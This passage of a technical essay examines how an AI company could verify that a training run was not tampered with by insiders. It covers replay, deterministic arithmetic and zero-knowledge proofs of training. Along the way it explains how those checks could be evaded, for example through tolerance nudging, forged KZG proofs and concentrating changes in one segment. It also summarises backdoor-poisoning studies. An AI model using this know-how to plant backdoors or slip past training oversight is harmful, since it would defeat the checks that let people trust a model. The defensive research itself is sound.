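The draw that picks which segments to replay must come after the commitments to the saved states. An administrator who knew the selection in advance could tamper with other segments, and one who could still change the saved states after the draw could prepare untampered versions of the chosen segments. The suspect must not control the draw either. For example, the safety team can log the hash of a secret number before the run, reveal the number afterwards, and combine it with the log's final root to pick the segments. The training team can't predict the selection because it hasn't seen the number, and the logged hash prevents the safety team from changing the number later to spare a colleague.

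Step 5 is probably the hardest to arrange inside one company. If the same administrator runs the cluster and the verifier's machines, they can make the verifier's machines report a match without rerunning any training. The verifier's machines therefore need different administrators, but an executive who can replace those administrators can get around this too.

Like signed records and enclaves, replay can't catch poisoned data that reviewers approved.

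### The odds of catching a change

Suppose an insider alters m of the 200 segments and the verifier replays 20. The chance that the verifier picks at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(200 − m, 20) / C(200, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one altered segment P is 10%, and for ten it is about 66%. Replaying 51 segments would raise the second figure to 95%, but reaching 95% for a single altered segment takes 190, which is nearly the whole run.

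An insider will therefore try to make the whole change in one segment. If the change fits between two consecutive saved states, the chance of catching it equals the share of the run that the verifier replays, so saving states more often doesn't help much. Replaying 10% of the run gives a 10% chance of catching the change, which may deter an employee with a career to lose, but probably not someone working for a foreign government.

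The verifier can improve these odds by replaying suspicious segments as well as random ones. Replaying every segment in which the job paused, crashed or had an engineer logged in would catch the administrator who pauses the example run to insert fifty updates on other data. The verifier should also always replay the last segment, because no later training could weaken a change made there.

Replaying 20 segments takes about a tenth as much computation as the original run. A separate cluster one-tenth the size could replay them in about the time the original run takes, provided it can reproduce the larger cluster's arithmetic.

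Storage is less of a problem. The example run's 200 full states take up 168 terabytes, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 2.4 petabytes. The company can avoid most of this storage by choosing segments to replay during the run. As soon as the hash of a segment's final state is in the log, the verifier decides at random whether to replay that segment, and if not, the team deletes its starting state. But then nobody can replay a skipped segment that arouses suspicion later, so a company that can afford the disks should keep every state.

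Randomly selecting segments to replay while the run is still going also gives a cheater a reason to restart it. Liu and Sharma count an abandoned run as a failed one, since otherwise someone could keep restarting until the selection missed every altered segment. A company can't scrap weeks of training whenever a machine breaks, so it could instead log each restart and still replay any segment selected before the crash.

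### Linking each segment to the next

Replaying segments proves little unless each one starts exactly where the previous one ended. Suppose a run has 200 segments, and the company logs two hashes for each, one of its starting state and one of its final state. After segment 120, an administrator swaps in a poisoned model and lets training continue as declared. All 200 segments pass their replays because the change happened between two of them.

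The remedy is a single chain of 201 hashes, one for the initial state and one for the end of each segment. The hash that ends segment 120 then also starts segment 121. To swap the model, the administrator has to record a segment in which the declared training doesn't turn the start state into the end state, and replaying that segment will expose the swap.

The hashes need to cover the optimiser's values as well as the weights, because someone who could change those values between segments could steer the training without editing the weights directly. The first hash must match either starting weights generated from the committed seed or an earlier model with its own record, and the weights in the last state must match the released checkpoint.

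### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay as a way to settle who owns a model and to check work done by outside machines. The verifier first uses a statistical test to check whether the starting weights look random, or asks for a separate proof if they come from an earlier model. It then reruns only the largest updates from each pass through the data and accepts a rerun if the resulting weights are within a tolerance, δ, of the recorded ones.

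Both shortcuts turned out to be weaknesses. Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because a forger who skips most of the training needs large updates to reach the final weights. But Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, pointed out that a forger who knows this rule can control which updates the verifier reruns. This team, which included several of the original researchers, also exploited the tolerance to forge proofs with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without understanding much more about how training behaves.

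Fang and colleagues assumed that the forger had the finished model but not the intermediate states or the random seeds. An administrator has all three, and can tamper with the run as it happens instead of inventing a history afterwards. Random selection of the parts to replay and early commitments therefore matter even more inside a company.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues tried to verify which data went into a model. One of their defences is to derive the random seed from the dataset:

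s = H(H(d₁)‖H(d₂)‖…‖H(dₙ)‖r)

where H is a hash function, the d's are the data records, and r is a short number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of one record gives a completely different order, so a cheat can't design records to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen moment. For a company that already commits to its recipe, this also removes most of the recipe author's freedom to pick a convenient seed.

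They also found a way to check segments without retraining. A language model remembers data best just after training on it. For a record d and weights W, they measure

M(d, W) = (average error on held-out data) − (error on d)

and expect M to jump at the first saved state after the model trained on d. If a cheat invents saved states by blending two models, the jumps are missing. Testing 1% of the data in every segment costs about 1.3% as much as the original training, so a company could check all 200 segments this way and keep full replays for a few.

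The memory test can't detect secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which extra data to test. Choi and colleagues simulated such additions with GPT-2 by adding data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more from a different source. In both cases the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and a replay confirmed the change. The administrator's fifty extra updates would also make their segment 50% longer, so comparing how far the weights moved in each segment might well flag it.

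Someone cheating could hide the extra movement by leaving out as much approved data as they add, though the memory test can then reveal the omission. The researchers acknowledge that their tests miss modest additions to a few segments and can't yet detect an inserted backdoor or a small edit to the weights. Those are the changes an insider is most likely to want. Finding them requires replaying the right segment and comparing the results strictly enough to detect a small difference.

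### Why two honest runs differ

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

Several things change the order in which numbers are added during training. Each GPU adds up its own part of a sum before combining it with the others, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the numbers are grouped. Some operations add numbers in whatever order the processor's threads finish. Software may also time several versions of an operation and pick the fastest, which can differ from run to run.

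These effects are larger in the compact number formats that make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the words a language model predicted when split across two GPUs and across four. In a 4-bit format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the usual 16-bit format. Repeating the work on two GPUs gave identical results in both formats. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs that differ only in such small effects can produce meaningfully different models.

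A verifier who can't reproduce the arithmetic has to allow for some difference. Choi and colleagues use the relative error

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) < ε

where W₀ and W₁ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵ is the verifier's result. The error is measured relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, and ε is the limit.

An insider, such as an administrator, could use that allowance to nudge the weights in every segment by slightly less than the limit, always in the same direction. Ordinary rounding errors tend to point in different directions, so over 200 segments they add up to only about 14 times the error in one (the square root of 200). The deliberate nudges could add up to 200 times the size of one, while every segment still passes. These figures are rough, because later training can amplify or undo a nudge. But the limit can be generous.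 Fang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that needed a tolerance of 10% over 100 updates, and note that the verifier could have defeated it by checking shorter stretches.

If the rerun can match exactly, the verifier only has to compare two hashes, and an insider has no allowance to use.

### Making the arithmetic repeat

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made training match exactly on different types of GPU. Each GPU computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The GPUs' results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the differences.

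Rounding fails to remove small differences between GPUs when a value lies near the halfway point. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Doing this for every value would create new mismatches. If the trainer computes 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who computes 2.9999 and also rounds down will get 2. For this reason, the trainer records the direction only for values close enough to the halfway point for copying to be safe.

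Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with a 23-million-parameter image model and the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The weights matched exactly for every pair of GPU types. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per update. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storing the rounding records would be a serious problem for a large model. GPT-2 needed about 20 megabytes per update, with 512 tokens in each batch. At the same rate per token, an update on 8 million tokens would need roughly 300 gigabytes, and a larger model's extra layers would add to that. Over 20,000 updates, the 300 gigabytes alone would add up to about 6,000 terabytes, and the auditor would use almost none of it.

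The records also give a dishonest trainer some influence over the final model. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor uses can find the few values that the auditor will copy from the records, try different choices for them, and keep the model they like best. That probably isn't enough to plant a particular backdoor, because the data and settings still have to be right. The researchers leave open what else someone could achieve this way.

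Newer methods control the order of addition or make it irrelevant. Rhyner and colleagues take the second approach with 4-bit numbers. These numbers are so coarse that a computer can usually add their products in a 32-bit format without rounding, which makes the sum the same in any order. Their system, CertiSum, checks for this by expressing the products as whole multiples of a small unit and bounding the sum of their absolute values. If the bound is below 2²⁴, no partial sum needs rounding. In their tests, 99.2% of the outputs needed no more precision than this. CertiSum recomputes results that fail the check using exact arithmetic, and skips the check where it would rarely succeed, using exact arithmetic from the start.

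CertiSum produced identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for 200 updates of an 8-billion-parameter model. The CertiSum paper also lists the overhead of other systems, including Megatron Core (NVIDIA's widely used training library) and OPEN-1B (a published training run designed for replay on different hardware).

| System | What can change without affecting the result | Training time compared with an ordinary run |
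|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing; the set-up must be the same | 1.02 times |
| EasyScale | The number of GPUs that train copies of the model, within one GPU type | Under 1.01 times |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The type of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| CertiSum | The manufacturer, and how the work is divided | 1.12 to 1.61 times |
| OPEN-1B | The type of hardware | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

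The CertiSum figures are for its larger inputs, and the systems used different models and number formats, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

An AI company has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can buy its verifier the same type of GPU. But Megatron Core's method, with its 2% overhead, gives an exact match only if the replay divides the work in the same way as the original run, so replaying a run on 4,096 GPUs might require 4,096 GPUs. Few companies will leave that many idle for a verifier, and borrowing the original cluster would put the replay back under the suspect's control. A company should therefore choose a method that lets a smaller cluster reproduce the work of a larger one. Such a method adds overhead to all 20,000 updates in the original run, including those that nobody replays.

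Companies have other reasons to accept the loss of speed from making training repeatable. *DASH* (2026), which describes a faster way to schedule repeatable calculations, calls repeatable training increasingly standard in industry. It reports that existing methods reduce speed by up to 37.9%, and that its own method makes one of the slowest steps up to 1.28 times as fast. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built repeatable calculations into pre-training, post-training and inference with minimal overhead, partly to make hardware and software faults easier to find.

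One faulty processor can also produce a wrong number in an otherwise honest run, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering. Srivastava and colleagues borrowed a method from blockchain research for finding where two sides first disagree. If both sides have a hash of the state after every update in the segment, they compare the hashes at the midpoint, then repeat this within the half where the disagreement began. For 100 updates, this takes at most seven comparisons. A third party can then rerun the update where they diverged to see who is right, and engineers can check whether the original machine repeats the error.

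### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company can fix the questions, code and seeds in advance, but not the answers, since these depend on weights that don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their method, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a limitation.

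The simplest workaround is to log the answers and scores and treat them as training data. A verifier can then replay the updates as usual. But an insider could insert answers that the model never wrote, or raise the scores of answers that show a hidden behaviour, and the replayed updates would still match. So the verifier also has to regenerate the answers and score them again.

Until recently, it was hard to replay part of a run exactly. To save time, a server answers many questions together, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the answer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rewrote the calculations in September 2025 so that group size no longer affected the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical output 1,000 times in a row, with a slowdown of about 61.5%.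 The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped make a whole reinforcement-learning run reproducible. *Detent* (2026) presents a system that runs at close to normal speed.

Generation and training often use different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes these probabilities match exactly. This could also speed up verification, because a model generates text one token at a time but can compute the probabilities for a finished text in one pass. A verifier could use those probabilities and the logged random numbers to check that the model would have chosen each token.

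The verifier may not need the same GPUs to replay parts of the run. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but only for individual layers of a model.

Agents are harder to replay because they learn by searching the web, running programs or working with other models. A web page may have changed since the run, so the company has to record what each tool returned. An insider who can edit those records before anyone commits to them can still influence the training. If the tool is a program, the verifier can run it again, preferably from a saved copy of its environment. For a web page, the verifier can only check that nobody changed the record after the company logged it.

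### Checking only the last layers

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots* (Proof-of-Training-Steps), designed a check with insiders in mind, where the trainer might be a developer and the auditor the team's supervisor. After each update, the trainer hands over the new weights and the recipe. The auditor starts from the previous weights, holds the early layers fixed, and recomputes the update only for the last ones. If the results differ by more than a threshold based on repeated honest runs, the auditor rejects the update.

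The check relies on the finding that poisoned data noticeably changes a model's last layers. Seddik and colleagues tested the check while fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. For three of the models, the output layer alone revealed the poisoning once poisoned data made up about 10% of a batch. For the fourth, Llama 3.2-1B, the output layer revealed it only at 50%, but including a few more layers exposed lower rates. Verifying an update was up to three times as fast as the training step itself.

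A single update at these rates can do real damage. After one batch with 10% poison, Llama refused 56% of requests that contained the trigger, though results varied widely between runs. Catching the first bad update is therefore useful, and the check can do so during the run.

In a large run, though, 10% of a batch is a lot of records. If an update uses 4,000 records, the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Anthropic's experiment would make up only about 6% of the batch. That experiment doesn't show whether they would work in a single batch. The check also never compares the early layers, so it would miss an insider's edits if they were confined to those layers.

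The method has other limits. The auditor needs the same hardware and must check one update at a time, because errors build up when the early layers are held fixed. The method doesn't suit LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, and nobody has tried it on pre-training or reinforcement learning. A company that can replay updates exactly would do better to fully replay a random sample of them, because that check has no threshold that a hidden change could stay under.

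### Random checks during the run

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, takes such a sample during training. It records each update in a signed chain and reruns about 1% of the updates. Saving the full state after each update would take too long, so the system saves a sketch, a small set of numbers computed from the weights. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the result. It hashes the optimiser's values separately.

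For each update, the system records sketches from before and after, along with a hash of the data. It draws a random number only after recording these, and uses it to decide whether to rerun the update. A rerun has to reproduce the recorded sketch and the optimiser's values. The system also compares one weight chosen at random.

A sketch is much smaller than the weights, so some changes to the weights leave it the same. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter at least l + 1 numbers in any row it touches, where l is the number of columns in the narrow table. They also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen texts without changing its sketch. The sketch still revealed the change in every version they plotted, and versions whose sketches were closer to the original's behaved more like the original.

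The experiments used models of 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest, split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected secret additions, removals or replacements of training data when they were frequent enough for meaningful poisoning. It was far better at finding additions than the memorization test from proof-of-training-data.

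Those tests spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to find. If a rerun always exposes an altered update, a 1% sample catches k altered updates with probability

1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 95% for 300 updates but only 1% for one. An insider can fit a large change into one recorded update by fine-tuning a copy of the model elsewhere and presenting the result as that update's output. Swapping the weights between two updates would almost certainly fail, because the sketches on either side wouldn't match. But inside an update, only the random check stands in the way. Against this attack, replaying 20 of 200 segments gives ten times better odds, at roughly ten times the cost in reruns.

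The other weakness is that the reruns take place on the trainer's machines. The whole record depends on an obfuscated program, whose makers deliberately made its code hard to understand. This program holds the signing keys and selects what to check. It runs in the same environment as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as best-effort. In their small security test, an AI coding agent had the software and eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed. An administrator at an AI company would have months, full control of the machines and perhaps better agents.

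A company could reduce this dependence by sending the sampled updates to the verifier's own machines. A 1% sample of the example run is 200 updates, which would require sending about 168 terabytes of starting states over the whole run, a manageable amount. The verifier would also have to make the random draw, and the training machines would have to log their sketches before learning its outcome. Liu and Sharma also mention replacing the obfuscated program with a cryptographic proof that the checking code ran correctly, but they chose the obfuscated program because it is faster.

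## Can a cryptographic proof of training replace trust in staff?

Replaying a training run requires trusting the machines that run the replay, and using an enclave requires trusting its chip. A proof of training requires neither, because a false proof will fail verification even if an attacker controls all the hardware that produced it. Verification takes a fraction of a second.

The prover publishes commitments to the starting weights W₀, the data D and the final weights W_T, and then proves that

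W_T = Train(W₀, D, c)

where Train is a stated algorithm and c stands for its settings. The commitments tie the proof to particular files, so an insider can't reuse the proof of a clean run for a poisoned checkpoint. As in a replay, the settings need to include the data order and seeds, and poisoned data that reviewers approved still passes.

### From one update to one proof

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves each training update and then combines the proofs into one. Kaizen has to express each update as equations before proving it.

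Such systems calculate with whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, multiply every decimal number by 2¹⁶ and round it, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. In a simple network, the main equations for one layer are

Z = A W
G_W = Aᵀ G_Z
W′ = W − η G_W

Here A is the layer's input, W its weights, Z its output and W′ its new weights. G_Z and G_W are the rates at which the error changes with Z and W, and η is the step size.

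A network's layers multiply and add, but between layers it also applies functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To handle ReLU, the prover in zkDL supplies two extra values for each number z: its absolute value z′ and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. It then proves that z = z′(2s − 1) and that the output is z′s. For z = −3, z′ is 3 and s is 0, so the output is 0. The proof must also show that z′ isn't negative, because otherwise a dishonest prover could set z′ to −3 and s to 1 and get an output of −3 instead of 0.

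Language models also use exponentials and similar functions. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025), a newer system than Kaizen, handles these with lookup tables. The prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

The verifier now has to check the equations without redoing the multiplications. Kaizen, zkDL and SUMMER all use the sumcheck protocol, which tests a claimed total over a large table of numbers. For example, let f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy. The values of f over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9. Suppose a cheat claims the total is 10.

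1. The prover has to send a formula in x for the sum over both values of y. The honest formula is 5x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The cheat sends 6x + 2 instead.
2. The verifier confirms that 2 + 8 = 10, then picks a random value for x, say 4. The cheat has now claimed that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is 26, when it is really 22.
3. The cheat has to send another false formula, this time in y, to support the false total. The verifier picks a random value for y.
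4. The verifier compares the last formula with the true value of f at the two random points. In a real proof, the prover opens its commitments to supply that value.

The two formulas in the first step agree only at x = 0, so the cheat escapes that round only if the verifier happens to pick 0. In real systems, the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁴ values. A table with a million entries needs 20 rounds, one for each binary digit of an entry's position.

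*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for fine-tuning, computes each "random" value by hashing all the earlier messages, so the prover can work without the verifier present and anyone can check the proof later.

The example run would still produce 20,000 proofs. Kaizen combines them by making each proof cover the one before. The proof for update 2 shows that update 2 is correct and that a valid proof exists for update 1. The proof for update 3 does the same for update 2, and so on, so the last proof covers the whole run. That last proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however many updates there were. SUMMER, which folds its proofs with Merkle trees, reduces the size to 165 kilobytes and the checking time to 20 milliseconds.

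### Soundness and zero knowledge

Soundness protects the verifier from false proofs, and zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets. A proof is zero knowledge if a program that doesn't know the secrets could produce messages that look just like the real ones.

A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. The basic sumcheck protocol is sound, for example, but the prover reveals some values calculated from the weights and data. That wouldn't be a problem with an internal auditor who is allowed to see the weights. But dropping zero knowledge wouldn't make proofs practical, because Sun and colleagues describe its overhead as negligible for large computations.

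Zero knowledge is more useful for directors and outside auditors who are not allowed to see the weights. They could check the proof without receiving the 140 gigabytes of weights, which are trade secrets. However, they would learn only that the model came from the committed data, and would still depend on someone else to have inspected that data.

### What a proof costs

Proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training takes longer, involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite earlier work in which proofs took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training, even for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

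| System | Model | Time to prove one update | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Simple network, 10 million parameters | 0.83 to 0.86 seconds in groups of 16 or more; about 6 seconds singly | 0.18 to 0.84 seconds per update in those groups |
| SUMMER | Recurrent text model, 12 million | 70.1 seconds | 20 milliseconds for the whole run |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million | 22 minutes | 103 milliseconds for the whole run |
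| zkLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion, with only small added weights trained | 278 to 803 seconds for one data sample | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per update |

The zkDL and zkLoRA teams each used one NVIDIA A100 GPU. The zkLoRA figures include the time to make commitments, which was more than half the total. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure of 882 seconds for Kaizen. zkDL is over a thousand times as fast as Kaizen at a similar size, but it handles a simpler network and doesn't combine its proofs into one.

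A linear extrapolation from zkDL gives a first estimate for the example run. At one second per 10 million parameters, proving one update to 70 billion parameters takes 7,000 seconds on a single A100. Proving all 20,000 updates would take 140 million seconds, or over four years. Many GPUs could prove different groups of updates at once, so a hundred A100s would need about 16 days.

Allowing 7,000 seconds to prove an update is certainly too optimistic. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If an update covers 8 million tokens, an A100 at its full rated speed would need about three hours just to calculate the update, which is already longer than the time allowed for the proof.

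The extrapolation fails because it counts only the weights. Sun and colleagues used batches of at most 64 small images, so the weights made up most of the numbers in the proof. In a large language model, the values calculated for each token far outnumber the weights. If the model has 80 layers and each passes on 8,192 numbers per token, 8 million tokens produce about 5.2 trillion numbers. That is 75 times the number of weights, before counting the values calculated inside each layer.

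zkLoRA is a better starting point because it works on language models. Its slowest result, 803 seconds for one sample with 13 billion parameters, scales to about 4,300 seconds with 70 billion. At 4,000 samples per update, the whole run would need about 11,000 years of A100 time, or nearly three years on 4,096 GPUs. Samples in the same batch could probably share some of this work. On the other hand, ordinary training has to prove changes to all the weights, and common optimisers add square roots and divisions. The estimate also leaves out folding the proofs and splitting the model across machines. Storage adds up too, since proving updates in groups of 16 means keeping 16 full training states, or 13 terabytes, for each group in progress.

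*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a much higher estimate, about 500,000 times the computation used in training. At that rate, the proof for a three-week run would occupy the same cluster for almost 29,000 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000, so neither deserves much confidence, but a complete proof of a large run is infeasible under either. Liu and Sharma also judged such proofs usually too slow to be practical.

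zkLLMPoT doesn't avoid this problem, although its full title calls it a proof of training. Liang and colleagues prove how well a committed model scores on text that the auditor chooses after the commitment. They estimate that this would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on timings of the separate operations. The proof doesn't cover how the model got its weights, and they warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. A model altered by an insider could pass because its score may barely change. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models stayed within 0.006 nats of the original on ordinary conversations, while Liang and colleagues expect training on a new subject to change the score by about 0.3.

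### What proofs do about physical access

If proving a training run took little enough computation to be practical, proofs would stop attacks that defeat enclaves. When a technician alters weights in memory during an update, the result doesn't satisfy the proof's equations. Stealing a processor's key doesn't help because the proof doesn't use one. An administrator, or even an executive who controls every machine in the company, can halt the prover or delete its output but can't make it produce a valid proof that another model came from the declared run.

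Someone still has to check the proof on a computer that the suspect can't alter, and compare the proof's commitments with the approved ones. This is much easier to arrange than an independent cluster for replaying the training run. With a folded proof, each director could run the check on a personal laptop.

Connecting the proof to the model file takes longer. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit to a model's weights on an A100. An auditor who repeated this for the example run's final checkpoint would need about two and a half hours.

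The auditor also needs to know that the equations describe the approved training code. A recipe author who helps write them could leave out the test that z′ isn't negative, and the system would then accept proofs of false updates. Independent cryptographers should review the equations for this kind of omission, which ordinary testing can easily miss because proofs of correct updates still pass.

### A secret that forges proofs

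Some proof systems need a secret number during setup, and whoever runs the setup is supposed to destroy it. The KZG commitment scheme works this way, and it is a building block of *ZKTorch* (2025), a system for proving a finished model's answers.

In KZG, the prover turns its data into a polynomial f and commits to it as

C = g^f(τ)

where τ is the secret and g is a public element of a group in which nobody can feasibly recover a from gᵃ. The setup publishes g raised to the powers 1, τ, τ² and so on, which lets the prover compute C without knowing τ. To show that f(z) = y, the prover sends

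π = g^((f(τ) − y)/(τ − z))

Without τ, the prover can compute π only if y is the true value, because X − z divides the polynomial f(X) − y exactly only in that case. For someone who knows τ, τ − z is just a number, so they can raise C·g⁻ʸ to the power 1/(τ − z) and get a valid π for any y, true or false.

At an AI company, an administrator would probably run the setup and could keep a copy of τ. With it, they could forge a proof without access to the cluster or any hardware, and the forged proof would look like any other. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a random secret and then destroy it. Nobody learns τ as long as at least one of them is honest. The participants should include outsiders, as with the witnesses of a log, or the company could reuse the result of a public ceremony.

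The zkDL and zkLoRA systems avoid τ by using Hyrax commitments, which combine numbers s₁, s₂, … into the product g₁^s₁ · g₂^s₂ · …. The commitments are safe only if nobody knows how the g's are related. An insider who secretly chose g₂ = g₁ᵃ could change s₁ to s₁ + a and s₂ to s₂ − 1 without changing the commitment. Deriving the g's by hashing a public phrase prevents this, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

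### Proving the wrong arithmetic

GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, where the amount of rounding depends on the size of the number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that existing proofs instead cover a fixed-point version of the computation. If the cluster trains as usual and the prover then repeats the run in fixed-point arithmetic, the two runs end with different weights. If the company deploys the cluster's weights, its proof is valid only for a model that nobody uses, and an insider can tamper with the deployed model.

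The company could train in fixed-point arithmetic, as Sun and colleagues did. But the smallest change zkDL can represent is about 0.000015. Late in a long run, many updates to individual weights may be smaller than that, and rounding would erase them. Alternatively, the prover could show that each real update is close to the fixed-point result, but an insider could exploit that tolerance, as with an inexact replay.

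Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the floating-point operations themselves. During training, each GPU would commit to selected intermediate values, and devices on the network would record the traffic between machines. An auditor would later pick an update at random, and the company would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen entries in its tables were correct. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, because the proof has to reproduce the rounding exactly.

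Checking 4,605 entries of a table would miss a change to 1% of them with a probability of only

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

But if an insider alters one entry in 10,000, the same check misses the change 63% of the time. The change also goes undetected if the auditor never picks the altered update to check.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. They expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months. Kaizen and zkDL have both proved backpropagation, the backward calculation that produces the gradients, for models with 10 million parameters, though in fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, however, say that nobody has done so for a model with a million parameters or more. For an internal auditor who may see the weights, the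 proposal adds little to replay because the company has to rerun each selected update anyway.

Cryptographers are also working on proof methods that tolerate rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is one example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a version of sumcheck for approximate calculations could make their own design more efficient.

### Proving only the last steps

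A company might try to prove only the last segment, which a verifier should always replay. By the zkLoRA estimate, proving the final 100 updates of the example run would take a cluster of 4,096 A100s about five days. That is possible, but hard to justify for half a percent of the run.

Proving a small fine-tune is more realistic. Suppose a company adapts the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, using 1,000 updates of 16 samples each. At 4,300 seconds per sample, the proof would take a little over two years on one A100, or about eight days on 100 of them. The eight-day run would be practical before an important release.

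Checking zkLoRA's proofs would take longer than checking Kaizen's, because zkLoRA produces a set of proofs instead of a single one. Even for a 13-billion-parameter model, 16,000 samples would need up to 17 hours of checking and 3.7 terabytes of commitments. Folding the proofs should fix this but would add to the proving time. zkLoRA trains added weights in only one part of each layer and uses a plain gradient step. A proof of reinforcement learning would also have to cover the answers the model generates.

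An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can replay the same fine-tune with about as much compute as running it once. Spending eight days on 100 GPUs to generate a proof makes sense mainly when the auditor is not allowed to see the weights or has no suitable machines. The proof also covers only the fine-tune, so the starting model needs separate evidence, such as a replayed or enclave-attested run whose final weights match the proof's commitment to W₀.

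## What can an insider do without breaking the attestation?

Signed records, enclaves, replay and proofs of training provide evidence that a run followed its recipe, but not that the recipe was harmless. An insider who gets harmful material into the recipe before the company approves it doesn't need to forge anything, because every later check compares the run with that recipe, and the two match.

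Besides the training data itself, an insider could shape its order, the random seeds, the training code, the compiler, the filters that clean the data, the models or programs that score answers in reinforcement learning, and any older model that wrote training examples.

### How much poison an attack needs

The figure of 250 malicious documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

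They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never worked. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the attack still worked on them, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

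Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger switch the model's language more than 80% of the time.

The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean data mostly removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) stayed constant, but it failed if the learning rate shrank towards the end. An insider who controls the order and settings can make the same poison more effective, so reviewers need to approve the data, its order and the training settings together.

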